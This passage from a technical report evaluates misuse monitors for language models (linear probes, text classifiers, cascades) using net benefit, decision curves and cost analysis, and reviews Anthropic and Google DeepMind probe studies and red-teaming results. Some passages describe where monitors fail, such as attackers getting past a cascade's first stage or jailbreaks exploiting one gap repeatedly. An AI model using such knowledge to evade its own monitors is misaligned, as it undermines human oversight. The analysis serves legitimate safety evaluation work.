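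Two separate intervals can still mislead a developer who wants to draw a conclusion about both rows at once. In the diabetes study, the event NRI was 0.062 (interval 0.022 to 0.102) and the non-event NRI was 0.038 (interval 0.032 to 0.044). Taken alone, the first interval rules out an event NRI of 0.02. But Mühlenbruch and colleagues also drew an ellipse that covers both components jointly with 95% confidence, and it included an event NRI of 0.02 combined with a non-event NRI of 0.035.

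A developer who uses a cascade should not build the table only from exchanges in the uncertain middle range. Cook warns that an NRI limited to people at intermediate risk can be large and statistically significant even when the new marker moves people at random. Harmful exchanges in this range tend to lie nearer the upper boundary and harmless ones nearer the lower, so random changes push more of the harmful ones up and more of the harmless ones down. The correction Cook mentions requires data across all scores, so the developer must run both monitors on a sample of all traffic, including exchanges the cascade would normally clear.

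## Net benefit and the cost of monitoring

Whether Monitor C improves on Monitor A depends on how many false flags a developer would accept for one more catch. Neither the AUC nor the ordinary NRI lets the developer specify this number. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced net benefit, a measure that includes it in the calculation.

### Deriving net benefit

Suppose an exchange has a probability $p$ of being harmful. If it is harmful, flagging it brings a benefit $b$ compared with letting it through. If it is harmless, flagging it does harm $h$. Flagging is worthwhile on average when $pb$ exceeds $(1-p)h$. At the threshold probability $p_t$ the two are equal, so

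$$\frac{h}{b} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold. A developer who would flag an exchange with a 10% chance of being harmful, but nothing less likely, is treating one catch as worth nine false flags. Net benefit uses the same odds to convert false positives (FP) into the unit of true positives (TP), where $n$ is the number of cases:

$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{n} - \frac{\mathrm{FP}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

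Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare calculating net benefit to working out the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars, which requires converting one currency first. Their medical example concerns 100 men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen, a blood marker. Doctors would normally biopsy all of them, and 25 have an aggressive cancer. With a new marker, doctors would do only 72 biopsies and find 22 of the cancers. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as 1/9 of a cancer found. The net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men, and that of the marker is 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. At this weight, the men would be slightly better off without the marker, even though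 it detects 88% of the cancers.

The benefit $b$ is the difference in loss between missing a case and catching it, which is usually less than the full loss from a miss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease causes a loss of 95 units, a detected and treated one still causes a loss of 15, and an unneeded intervention causes a loss of 5. The benefit of detection is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold probability is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%. For a monitor, $b$ depends on what happens after the flag. Blocking an answer before the user sees it may prevent most of the damage, while a review the next day may prevent very little.

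### The net benefit of Monitors A, B and C

Suppose the developer judges one missed harmful exchange to be as bad as 100 wrongful flags. The weight is then 1/100, and the threshold probability is 1/101, or just under 1%.

| Monitor | True positives | False positives | False positives ÷ 100 | Net benefit per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 900 | 9 | 71 |
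| C | 78 | 4,000 | 40 | 38 |

A net benefit of 60 per million means Monitor A is as useful as a monitor that catches 60 harmful exchanges per million with no false flags. A perfect monitor would score 100, the number of harmful exchanges per million. Flagging nothing scores zero, and flagging everything scores −9,899.

Monitor B's net benefit is 11 per million higher than Monitor A's, and Monitor C's is 22 per million lower, even though C's NRI against A is positive. The two measures disagree because the NRI implicitly weights a catch here as equal to 9,999 false flags, while net benefit weights it as equal to 100. Net benefit also removes the reward for simply lowering a threshold. Letting Monitor A flag 4,000 harmless exchanges to catch about 83 harmful ones raised its NRI but would cut its net benefit from 60 to 43 per million.

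Part of Monitor C's deficit also comes from its threshold. In the normal model, C's error rates imply a separation of about 3.4 between harmful and harmless scores, compared with 3.6 for A. With the best threshold for this weight, C's net benefit would rise to about 53, still below A's. A developer should choose each monitor's threshold for the same weight before comparing them.

Net benefit also depends on prevalence. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes it in a form that makes this visible, where $\pi$ is the prevalence and $w$ is the odds at the threshold:

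$$\mathrm{NB} = \mathrm{TPR} \times \pi - \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\pi) \times w$$

In a test set that is half harmful, Monitor B's net benefit would exceed A's by 0.05, or 50,000 per million instead of 11. An evaluator using such a test set therefore has to combine its TPR and FPR with the prevalence of harmful exchanges in real traffic. If harmful exchanges were ten times rarer than in the example, A's net benefit would be −3 per million and B's −1. B would still be better than A, but at these thresholds the developer would do better with no monitor.

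### Decision curves

Few developers could justify a figure of exactly 100. A decision curve doesn't require a single figure, because it plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, with reference lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing. The table similarly shows net benefit for the three monitors at a few weights.

| False flags as bad as one miss | Threshold probability | A | B | C |
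|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 20 | 35 | −122 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 50 | 62 | −2 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 60 | 71 | 38 |
| 375 | 0.27% | 67 | 78 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 69 | 79 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 70 | 80 | 78 |

Monitor B does better than A and C at every weight, so a developer choosing among these three does not need to settle on a weight. Monitor C does better than A only if a miss is worse than 375 false flags. In the prostate example, the choice does depend on the weight, because using the marker is worse than biopsying everyone at threshold probabilities below about 11% and better above that.

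The table keeps each monitor's threshold fixed. A full decision curve moves the threshold along with the weight, so that at a threshold probability of 1% the monitor flags every exchange it scores above 0.01. This works only if the scores are calibrated. A probe trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have a very poor decision curve even if it ranked the exchanges well. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, suggest adding a second curve that uses the best available cut-off at each weight. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit the developer could gain by recalibrating the scores alone.

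Another solution is to choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total of errors, weighted by how serious each kind is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who would accept nine unnecessary operations to find one cancer should operate when the risk is at least 10%. But ADNEX underestimated the risk in their data, which contained 23% more cancers than it predicted, and the cut-off with the lowest weighted total was a score of 6%. Developers can choose a probe's cut-off in the same way, provided they measure the result on different data.

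Millard and Flach point out that differences in net benefit on a decision curve are not comparable across thresholds, because net benefit is measured in catches and the value of a catch can vary with the threshold. Monitor B's lead over A shrinks from 15 per million at the top of the table to 10 at the bottom, but B does not necessarily matter less to a developer who fears misses more, since each catch may be worth much more to that developer. Millard and Flach favour a related plot, the Brier curve, which keeps the combined cost of the two errors constant. At any single threshold, the same model is always best on both plots.

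### Net benefit in current statistical advice

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models. They asked whether each measure is proper and whether it reflects only statistical performance or only the value of decisions. They found that 17 measures passed both tests, and they recommend that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. They make the same recommendations in the version published in the *Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). In the 2024 version, they call the NRI invalid because it is not proper.

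They reject the common claim that the AUC misleads when cases are rare, which may surprise developers who work with very rare harm. Their reason is that the AUC measures only how well a model separates the two groups. But they also say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, so they want net benefit reported beside it.

They advise against the partial AUC, which Pepe and colleagues prefer for screening. Their objection is that the lowest acceptable TPR or highest acceptable FPR depends on the prevalence and on the other error rate, so a limit fixed in advance has no basis in costs and benefits. For a monitor, a fixed limit may have such a basis if the flags go to human reviewers. If the reviewers can read 1,000 flags a day, their capacity limits the FPR whatever weight the developer prefers, and the TPR at that FPR is a sensible measure. Without a capacity limit, the weight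 should determine the threshold.

### The test trade-off and the deployment rule

Net benefit as calculated so far leaves out the cost of running the monitor. Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2012), in *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff*, bring it in by asking how many times doctors must use a new marker for each additional true positive. This number is the test trade-off, and it is one divided by the increment in net benefit:

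$$\text{test trade-off} = \frac{1}{\Delta\mathrm{NB}}$$

For Monitor B, the probe adds 11 net catches (catches after the deduction for false flags) per million exchanges, so the developer has to run it on about 91,000 exchanges for each extra net catch. Whether that is too many depends on how much each use costs. Baker (2024) suggests in *Evaluating Risk Prediction with Data Collection Costs* that 3,000 invasive tests for one true positive may be too many, but running a probe costs far less than an invasive test.

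Multiplying the trade-off by the added cost per exchange gives the price of one net catch. Deployment is worthwhile if that price is below the value of a catch, or equivalently if

$$\Delta\mathrm{NB} \times V > \Delta c$$

where $V$ is the value of one catch and $\Delta c$ is the added cost per exchange. Vickers and colleagues use the same logic in another form. They ask doctors how many tests they would do to find one case if the test were perfect. For magnetic resonance imaging before a prostate biopsy, the answer might be 30 scans, so they would subtract 1/30 from the net benefit of any model that needs the scan.

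$V$ depends on the weight. If a false flag costs $1 in reviewers' time and annoyance to users, and a miss is as bad as 100 false flags, a catch is worth $100. Monitor B's increment is then worth $0.0011 per exchange. The next table compares this with invented costs, assuming the model itself costs one cent per exchange to run.

| Addition to Monitor A, with B's improvement | Added cost per exchange | Cost per extra net catch |
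|---|---|---|
| Probe, computation only (0.1% of the model's cost) | $0.00001 | $0.91 |
| Probe, plus $500,000 of development over 1 billion exchanges | $0.00051 | $46 |
| Probe, plus $500,000 of development over 10 million exchanges | $0.05001 | $4,546 |
| Second text classifier (25% of the model's cost) | $0.0025 | $227 |

If each catch is worth $100, the probe is a good investment for the larger developer and a poor one for the smaller. The cost of computation hardly affects either result. With these figures, the probe pays for itself after about 460 million exchanges, provided the developer does not replace the model before then. A text classifier with the same improvement would not be worth its running cost at any volume.

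These figures are uncertain because Monitor B's gain in catches had a 95% interval of about 2 to 18. With the 100 fewer false flags included, that interval puts the increment between 3 and 19 per million and the trade-off between about 53,000 and 330,000 exchanges. Vickers and colleagues advise generally choosing the option with the highest net benefit, whatever the size of the difference. That advice holds when both options cost the same to run, but if one costs more, the difference must be large enough to justify the extra cost.

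### What a monitor costs

A linear probe needs thousands of times fewer operations than even a small text classifier, but some other white-box monitors need much more compute than a linear probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use an overhead of 0.1% of the monitored model's compute for a simple probe, which they call illustrative. They use 3% for a probe that first has the model read an added question about the input. A copy of the model's last layer retrained as a classifier adds 4.25%, and separate text classifiers add between 0.6% and 25%.

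The other costs of a probe are harder to calculate. Retraining means running the training examples through each new model, fitting a new probe and validating it. Automatic labels reduce this work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a text classifier and found that about a quarter of their dataset was enough. Validation is harder to automate because its purpose is to check whether the new probe makes mistakes that other monitors don't.

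Long conversations make a probe more expensive to train because their activations take up so much storage. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 values per layer, storing each value in two bytes takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Developers can avoid most of this storage by keeping only one layer or recomputing the activations each time, but a probe trained on one layer may detect less, and recomputing takes more processor time. Training only on short text saves money but leaves the probe untested on the long agent runs where it may matter most.

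A probe also has to run inside the software that serves the model, which engineers change often, whereas a text classifier can run as a separate service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* credits 14 people with work on the infrastructure for probes and classifiers, though some of that work would have been necessary for text classifiers alone.

A probe usually delays the user's answer less than a separate classifier does. When monitoring responses, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, whereas a separate classifier's score arrives later by at least the time it takes to run its own network once. The difference is smaller for prompts, because a small text classifier can run in parallel with the model. A probe that needs an added question delays the answer, because the monitored model has to process the question too.

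Finally, a white-box monitor requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through another firm's interface generally sees only text, so it can't use a probe unless the provider offers one. It can build its own probe for an open-weight model that it runs itself.

### The cost and the ceiling of a cascade

A cascade lets a developer keep an expensive text classifier while running it on only a little of the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost as

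$$C = C_1 + f \times C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage forwards. Harmful traffic is so rare that it hardly affects the total. Suppose the first stage is a probe with an overhead of 0.1%, the second is a text classifier with an overhead of 25%, and the probe forwards 5.5% of traffic, the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report for their production system. The total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything.

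The probe accounts for only a fifteenth of this cost, so making it cheaper would save little. Making it more accurate would save much more, because it would forward less harmless traffic. By contrast, in a cascade of two text classifiers that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost, because it cost about a third as much per input as the second and forwarded only about 10% of traffic. Replacing that first stage with a probe would eliminate most of its cost.

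The saving comes with a limit on detection. In a screening cascade, the second stage never sees what the first stage clears, so

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{cascade}} = \mathrm{TPR}_1 \times P(\text{second stage flags} \mid \text{harmful and forwarded}) \le \mathrm{TPR}_1$$

Here $\mathrm{TPR}_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage forwards. If the probe forwards 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the text classifier would catch 70 of the 100 on its own, the cascade catches between 65 and 70, depending on how many of the five unforwarded exchanges the classifier would have caught. Counting the probe's score in the final verdict can raise detection among the forwarded exchanges, but it can't recover the five that the probe cleared.

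The deployment rule also applies to a cascade that detects slightly less. Suppose that, per million exchanges, the cascade catches 67 harmful ones and wrongly flags 800 harmless ones, for a net benefit of 59 against Monitor A's 60. At the invented prices, the developer loses one net catch, worth $100, but saves about $2,350 in computation per million exchanges, so the cascade is a much better choice.

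The probe can also improve the result by removing false flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some of their cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, probably because the first stage cleared many exchanges that the second would have wrongly flagged. But they warn that this gain may disappear if attackers learn to get past the first stage. Suppose such attackers reduced the share of harmful exchanges that the probe forwards from 95% to 50%. The cascade's net benefit would then be at most 42. At $100 a catch, losing 18 net catches would still cost less than the cascade saves. If a catch were worth $1,000 and a false flag still cost $1, the developer would lose almost $20,000 per million exchanges to save $2,350.

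### Probes that work on more than one model

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to avoid retraining probes for each new model. A standard probe trained on one model fails on another because the same entry in the activation vector means something different there. When they moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same activation vector length, the probes did no better than chance.

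Their solution is to describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, which they call anchors. They run the anchors through a model once and store the activations from all layers as one long vector per anchor. For each new text, they calculate the angle between its vector and that of every anchor:

$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

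With 600 anchors, each text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. If the same texts are similar in two models, a probe trained on the angles from one should work on the angles from the other. Moving the probe to a new model only requires running the anchors through that model, without labeling examples from it.

Bakker and Louizos tested safety monitoring on two sets of prompts and six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each probe to predict whether a model's response was unsafe, and used the other models to choose which probe to transfer. The table gives AUCs.

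| Test | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

On average, the transferred probes kept 85% of the same-model anchored probes' advantage over chance. They did worse on three models from families outside the original group, with AUCs between 0.575 and 0.876. The lowest figures are imprecise because these newer models gave few unsafe answers to the BeaverTails prompts. The losses were also larger at an FPR of 10% than in AUC, and a developer would normally need a much lower FPR.

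The method is more promising for updates to the same model. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models after training the probes, and the anchored probes held up better than the standard ones. On trivia questions, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one gave near-chance performance.

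Portability also requires more computation at run time. Comparing each token with 600 anchors across all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 160 million operations, roughly 600 times as many as a linear probe on the same activations, but still only about a fiftieth as many as a small text classifier.

A portable probe also saves the developer less than it first appears. The safety labels came from Llama Guard, a text classifier that could label the new model's responses automatically as well. Where those labels are good enough, fitting a new standard probe takes little effort, and on these tests it detects more than the portable one. A portable probe is more useful when labels are expensive or the developer can't share the data. Even then, the developer needs some labelled examples from the new model to check that the transfer worked. A text classifier can be moved to a new model without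 any of these steps, so the transferred probe still has to improve on one.

### Who sets the weights

One objection to net benefit is that the weight is subjective. Vickers and colleagues accept this but say an evaluator needs only a reasonable range. They quote a urologist who thinks nobody should have a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer is below 5%, since infection alone affects about 4% of biopsied patients. HeUrologist also thinks few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%.

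A developer can estimate the weight implied by its current monitor's threshold by reading a sample of the exchanges that score just above it. If about 1 in 100 of them is harmful, and the developer is content to keep flagging such exchanges, the implied weight is about 99 false flags per catch. The threshold is wrong if the developer finds that figure unreasonable.

The medical argument applies less well when deciding whose preferences count. A patient who might have cancer bears both the risk of a missed tumour and the discomfort of an unnecessary biopsy. With a monitor, the developer and its legitimate users bear most of the burden of false flags, while the victims of a missed harmful exchange may be strangers. A developer choosing the weight alone therefore has a financial reason to set it too low. Publishing the results across the full range of weights would let outsiders check whether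 the decision depends on that choice.

### Pricing a rare catastrophe

A developer can at least guess the cost of most kinds of misuse, but this is much harder for an exchange that might help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose a missed exchange has a one in a million chance of leading to a disaster that costs $10 billion, and that flagging it would prevent the disaster. Catching that exchange is then worth $10,000. If the chance is one in 100,000, catching it is worth $100,000, and no data exist to show which estimate is closer.

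Once a miss is worse than about 50,000 false flags, flagging all traffic has a higher net benefit than Monitor B at its present threshold. The developer could lower the threshold first, but with a large enough weight on misses, the best policy is always to flag everything, which is absurd. A developer who refuses to do that has accepted some limit on the weight. A separate monitor with its own weight for the most dangerous subjects can keep ordinary traffic from facing thresholds meant for weapons.

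A developer can sometimes choose between monitors without knowing how many false flags are as bad as one miss. In the normal model, Monitor A with a lower threshold catches more than Monitor C for the same number of false flags, so it is the better choice however bad a catastrophe would be. At its original threshold, Monitor A is worse than Monitor C if a miss is more than 375 times as bad as a false flag.

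Net benefit also adds up catches as if they were independent. An attacker whose request fails can try again, so a catch may only delay the harm unless the developer also suspends the account. A single jailbreak that always works can exploit one gap in the monitor thousands of times. Two monitors with the same TPR can therefore carry different risks if one misses scattered exchanges and the other misses everything written in a particular cipher.

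### Flags that cost different amounts

The standard formula also gives every false flag the same weight. In a cascade, a flag from the first stage costs a fraction of a cent in computation. A flag sent to a reviewer takes a few minutes to check, and one that blocks a legitimate researcher may lose the developer a customer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. If false flags fall mainly on biologists and chemists, they probably do more harm on average than flags spread across all users.

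The remedy is to sort the false flags into types and give each its own weight:

$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{n} - \sum_k w_k \frac{\mathrm{FP}_k}{n}$$

Here $\mathrm{FP}_k$ is the number of false flags of type $k$, and $w_k$ is the harm of one such flag as a fraction of the benefit of a catch. In the reclassification table, Monitor B adds 300 false flags and removes 400. If each new false flag does twice as much harm as an ordinary one, B's increment falls from 11 to 8 per million. If each does five times as much, the increment is −1, and the developer should keep A.

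The same applies to the harmful exchanges. B gains 14 and loses 4, so it has no advantage if each of the 4 it loses is about four times as serious as each of the 14 it gains.

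## Evidence from misuse detection in deployed models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tested probes on their own commercial models and then deployed probes. They describe the work in three studies published between June 2025 and January 2026. The researchers mainly wanted cheaper monitoring, so a developer who wants to know what a probe adds to a text classifier sometimes has to calculate this from the published numbers.

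### One retrained layer against a separate classifier

In the June 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests for information about biological weapons. They guarded the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family and used four smaller models from the same family as text classifiers, each using between 0.6% and 25% of the guarded model's compute.

The researchers trained every monitor on the same synthetic prompts and tested it on about 6,500 harmful ones. About 4,000 were rewritten versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and some of the rewriting methods did not appear in training. The other 2,500 were red-teamers' prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Claude 3.5 models. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so false positive rates were higher than in ordinary traffic. The researchers scored each monitor by its log-scaled AUC for false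 positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier. The probe with a running average, and another that read the activations after an added question, performed between the text classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead. The best white-box monitor was a copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained as a classifier. Its illustrative overhead was 4.25%, and it did about as well as the text classifier with 25% overhead. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear further gain.

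A developer considering a replacement therefore has a stronger case for the retrained layer than for the probe. The retrained layer would cut the compute used for monitoring to about a sixth, with little or no loss of detection. Replacing the classifier that uses 25% of the model's compute with a probe would save more compute but detect less misuse. The probe matches a classifier that uses 2% of the model's compute, so a developer who would otherwise run that classifier saves at most about 2%.

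Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested triage. Their second stage was the full-size model retrained as a classifier, which takes as much compute to run as the guarded model. Putting the running-average probe or the retrained layer in front of it cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Few developers would run the full-size classifier on all traffic, so the 25% classifier is a more useful comparison. The cascade uses less than 10% of the guarded model's compute, so the 25% classifier uses at least 2.5 times as much as the cascade.

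The study did not average a probe's scores with a text classifier's, so it did not test whether adding a probe to a classifier improves detection. The only hint that it might is that some cascades slightly outperformed their second stage alone.

The small text classifiers may also have been weaker than they needed to be. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained each on an amount of data proportional to its size, and they note that much more data, or training on a larger model's outputs, might make small classifiers the better choice. The red-teamers also did not target the probes. They were working against other defences and did not know that probes would later be run on their prompts. The researchers warn that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

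On data like the training set, the retrained layers had much higher losses than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. A developer who validated the monitors only on such data would have rejected the retrained layers. Their advantage appeared on new kinds of prompt, probably because they use the features of a larger model.

### Training a probe to score an unfinished response

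Cunningham, Wei and colleagues extended this work to whole exchanges in January 2026. Their probe scores a response while the model is still writing it, but the training label describes the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that passage a low score.

Their solution has two parts. They average the probe's raw scores (before the sigmoid) over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. They then weight each position's loss by how harmful the probe considers it:

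$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $y$ is the label, and $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers used 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 2. With equal weights, the loss is 2.72, almost all of it from the two low scores. With the new weights, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight and the loss is only 0.15, so scoring the opening as harmless adds little to the loss. If the exchange were harmless, the same scores and weights would give a loss of 2.1, almost all of it from the high score. The probe therefore learns to avoid even brief false alarms, which matter because a single flag stops the response.

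In tests on recorded attacks, probes with both changes let through the fewest harmful responses, about 1.4%, while probes with neither let through the most.

### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

The researchers tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared the share of attacks that succeeded. The probe, which read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, nearly matched a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another about a third the size of that classifier.

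The researchers then averaged the raw scores of pairs of monitors and compared each pair with its individual monitors at the same FPR, which is the comparison needed to judge an add-on. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, substantially lower than either monitor alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, which shows that averaging two monitors does not always produce the same gain.

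To explain the result, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two monitors rank the same exchanges. The probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than the two text classifiers were. Combining monitors can improve detection more when their errors are less correlated, as in the normal model.

The researchers chose the weights for each pair by minimising attack success on the test set itself, which favours the combinations. The bias is probably small for the pair that matters, because equal weights did nearly as well. The production system uses similar weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

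The probe's gain may also have come from better training labels, which were produced by a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku. If so, a text classifier trained on the same labels might have achieved some of that gain. But the original labels from the synthetic data worked about as well, which makes this explanation less likely.

The correlations come only from attack attempts, so they do not show whether the two monitors agree on the highest-scoring harmless exchanges, which set the threshold. More importantly, the earlier systems in the paper used only text classifiers. If the recorded attacks were aimed at those systems, the attackers were trying to fool text classifiers, not probes. A probe would then seem to fill gaps in the text classifier partly because nobody had yet searched for gaps in the probe.

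### What the production figures support

Red-teamers attacked the final system, the production cascade described earlier, which combines a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a text classifier built on Haiku 4.5. They could earn up to $35,000 for finding a method that worked across eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

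| System | Guarded model | Compute (first system = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

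The paper reports a 40-fold compute saving over the exchange classifier. Only part of that comes from the probe, since a more efficient version of the text classifier would have cut compute threefold on its own. The fair baseline is the cascade without a probe, and the saving over that is about eightfold. If the first system in the table added about 24% to the guarded model's compute, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for their original classifiers, the probe reduced the overhead from about 6.6% to 0.8%.

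This saving is well supported because it depends mainly on how much traffic the probe forwards, which the researchers measured at 5.5% over a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

The evidence for better detection is much weaker. The observed rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but these rates come from five vulnerabilities and one. Suppose the two cascades were equally robust. The production system received 198,000 of the 767,000 attempts, so each of the six vulnerabilities had a probability $q$ of 0.258 of turning up there. The chance of finding at most one there is

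$$P(X \le 1) = (1-q)^6 + 6q(1-q)^5 \approx 0.51$$

If the probe system and the text cascade were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the probe system would occur about half the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about one-eightieth to five, so the probe system could be far more robust than the text cascade or several times less robust. Even the exchange classifier's advantage over the original system, 2 vulnerabilities against 13, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

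More red-teaming would not easily show whether the systems' true rates differ. If the true rates equaled the observed ones, a study would need nearly eight million attempts against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the table covers only 1.7 million attempts in total. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but one person may submit thousands of variations on a single idea, so the real uncertainty is greater.

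The systems also guarded different models. The text cascade protected Claude Opus 4 and the probe system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may refuse more or fewer harmful requests by itself than Opus 4 does. Discussing an earlier comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little because the classifiers largely determine robustness, but with so few vulnerabilities, even a small effect could matter.

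The refusal rates did not match either. The probe system refused 0.05% of queries, which the researchers stress is far below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the text cascade refused only 0.036%, or about 140 fewer queries per million. Any gain in detection could come partly from the probe system's stricter setting, which a developer could also have given the text cascade.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, which had a probe at its front, and found no method that got it to answer all eight questions in detail. This result still makes a large, obvious weakness in the probe less likely. Both the recorded attacks and the live red-teaming suggest that the cheaper system, which uses a probe for triage, is not much worse. The evidence on whether adding a probe improves detection comes from the test on recorded attacks, where it is unclear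 what the attackers were trying to fool.

### A stated cost function for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The text monitors were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite, each prompted to classify the user's input but not fine-tuned for the task.

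Unlike most studies of monitors, this one states how much each kind of error matters. The researchers sorted their test data into ordinary traffic, "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) and real attacks. Their test error is a weighted average:

$$E = \frac{50\,\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,\overline{\mathrm{FNR}} + 2\,\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}_{\text{hard}}}{57}$$

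The FNR, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks missed, and each bar denotes an average over the datasets in that group.

The weights of 50 for false flags and 5 for misses apply to rates, not to individual errors, so how bad one miss is relative to one false flag depends on prevalence. In the invented example, where prevalence is 0.01%, one percentage point is 9,999 harmless exchanges but only one harmful one. The formula would therefore treat 9,999 false flags as equal to ten misses, which makes each miss as bad as about 1,000 false flags. At a prevalence of 1%, each miss would be as bad as only about ten. A developer who borrows these weights should first check what they imply for its own traffic.

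The next table gives the average error rates behind the results, along with the share of long-context attacks that each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Ordinary traffic flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed | Test error | Long-context attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 2.04% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 9.9% | 19.0% | 2.21% | 13.4% |
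| Attention probe, long training prompts | 0.9% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 2.38% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 0.2% | 6.7% | 35.9% | 3.53% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Mean linear probe | 0.8% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 6.18% | 99.1% |

The selected probe is the design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments. In the caption to their opening chart, they write that improved probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and later that one variant beats all the language models they tested. Their results do not support these claims, because every probe did worse than Flash and Pro, including that variant, which had a test error of 2.50%. Elsewhere they write, more accurately, that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro and better than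 Flash Lite.

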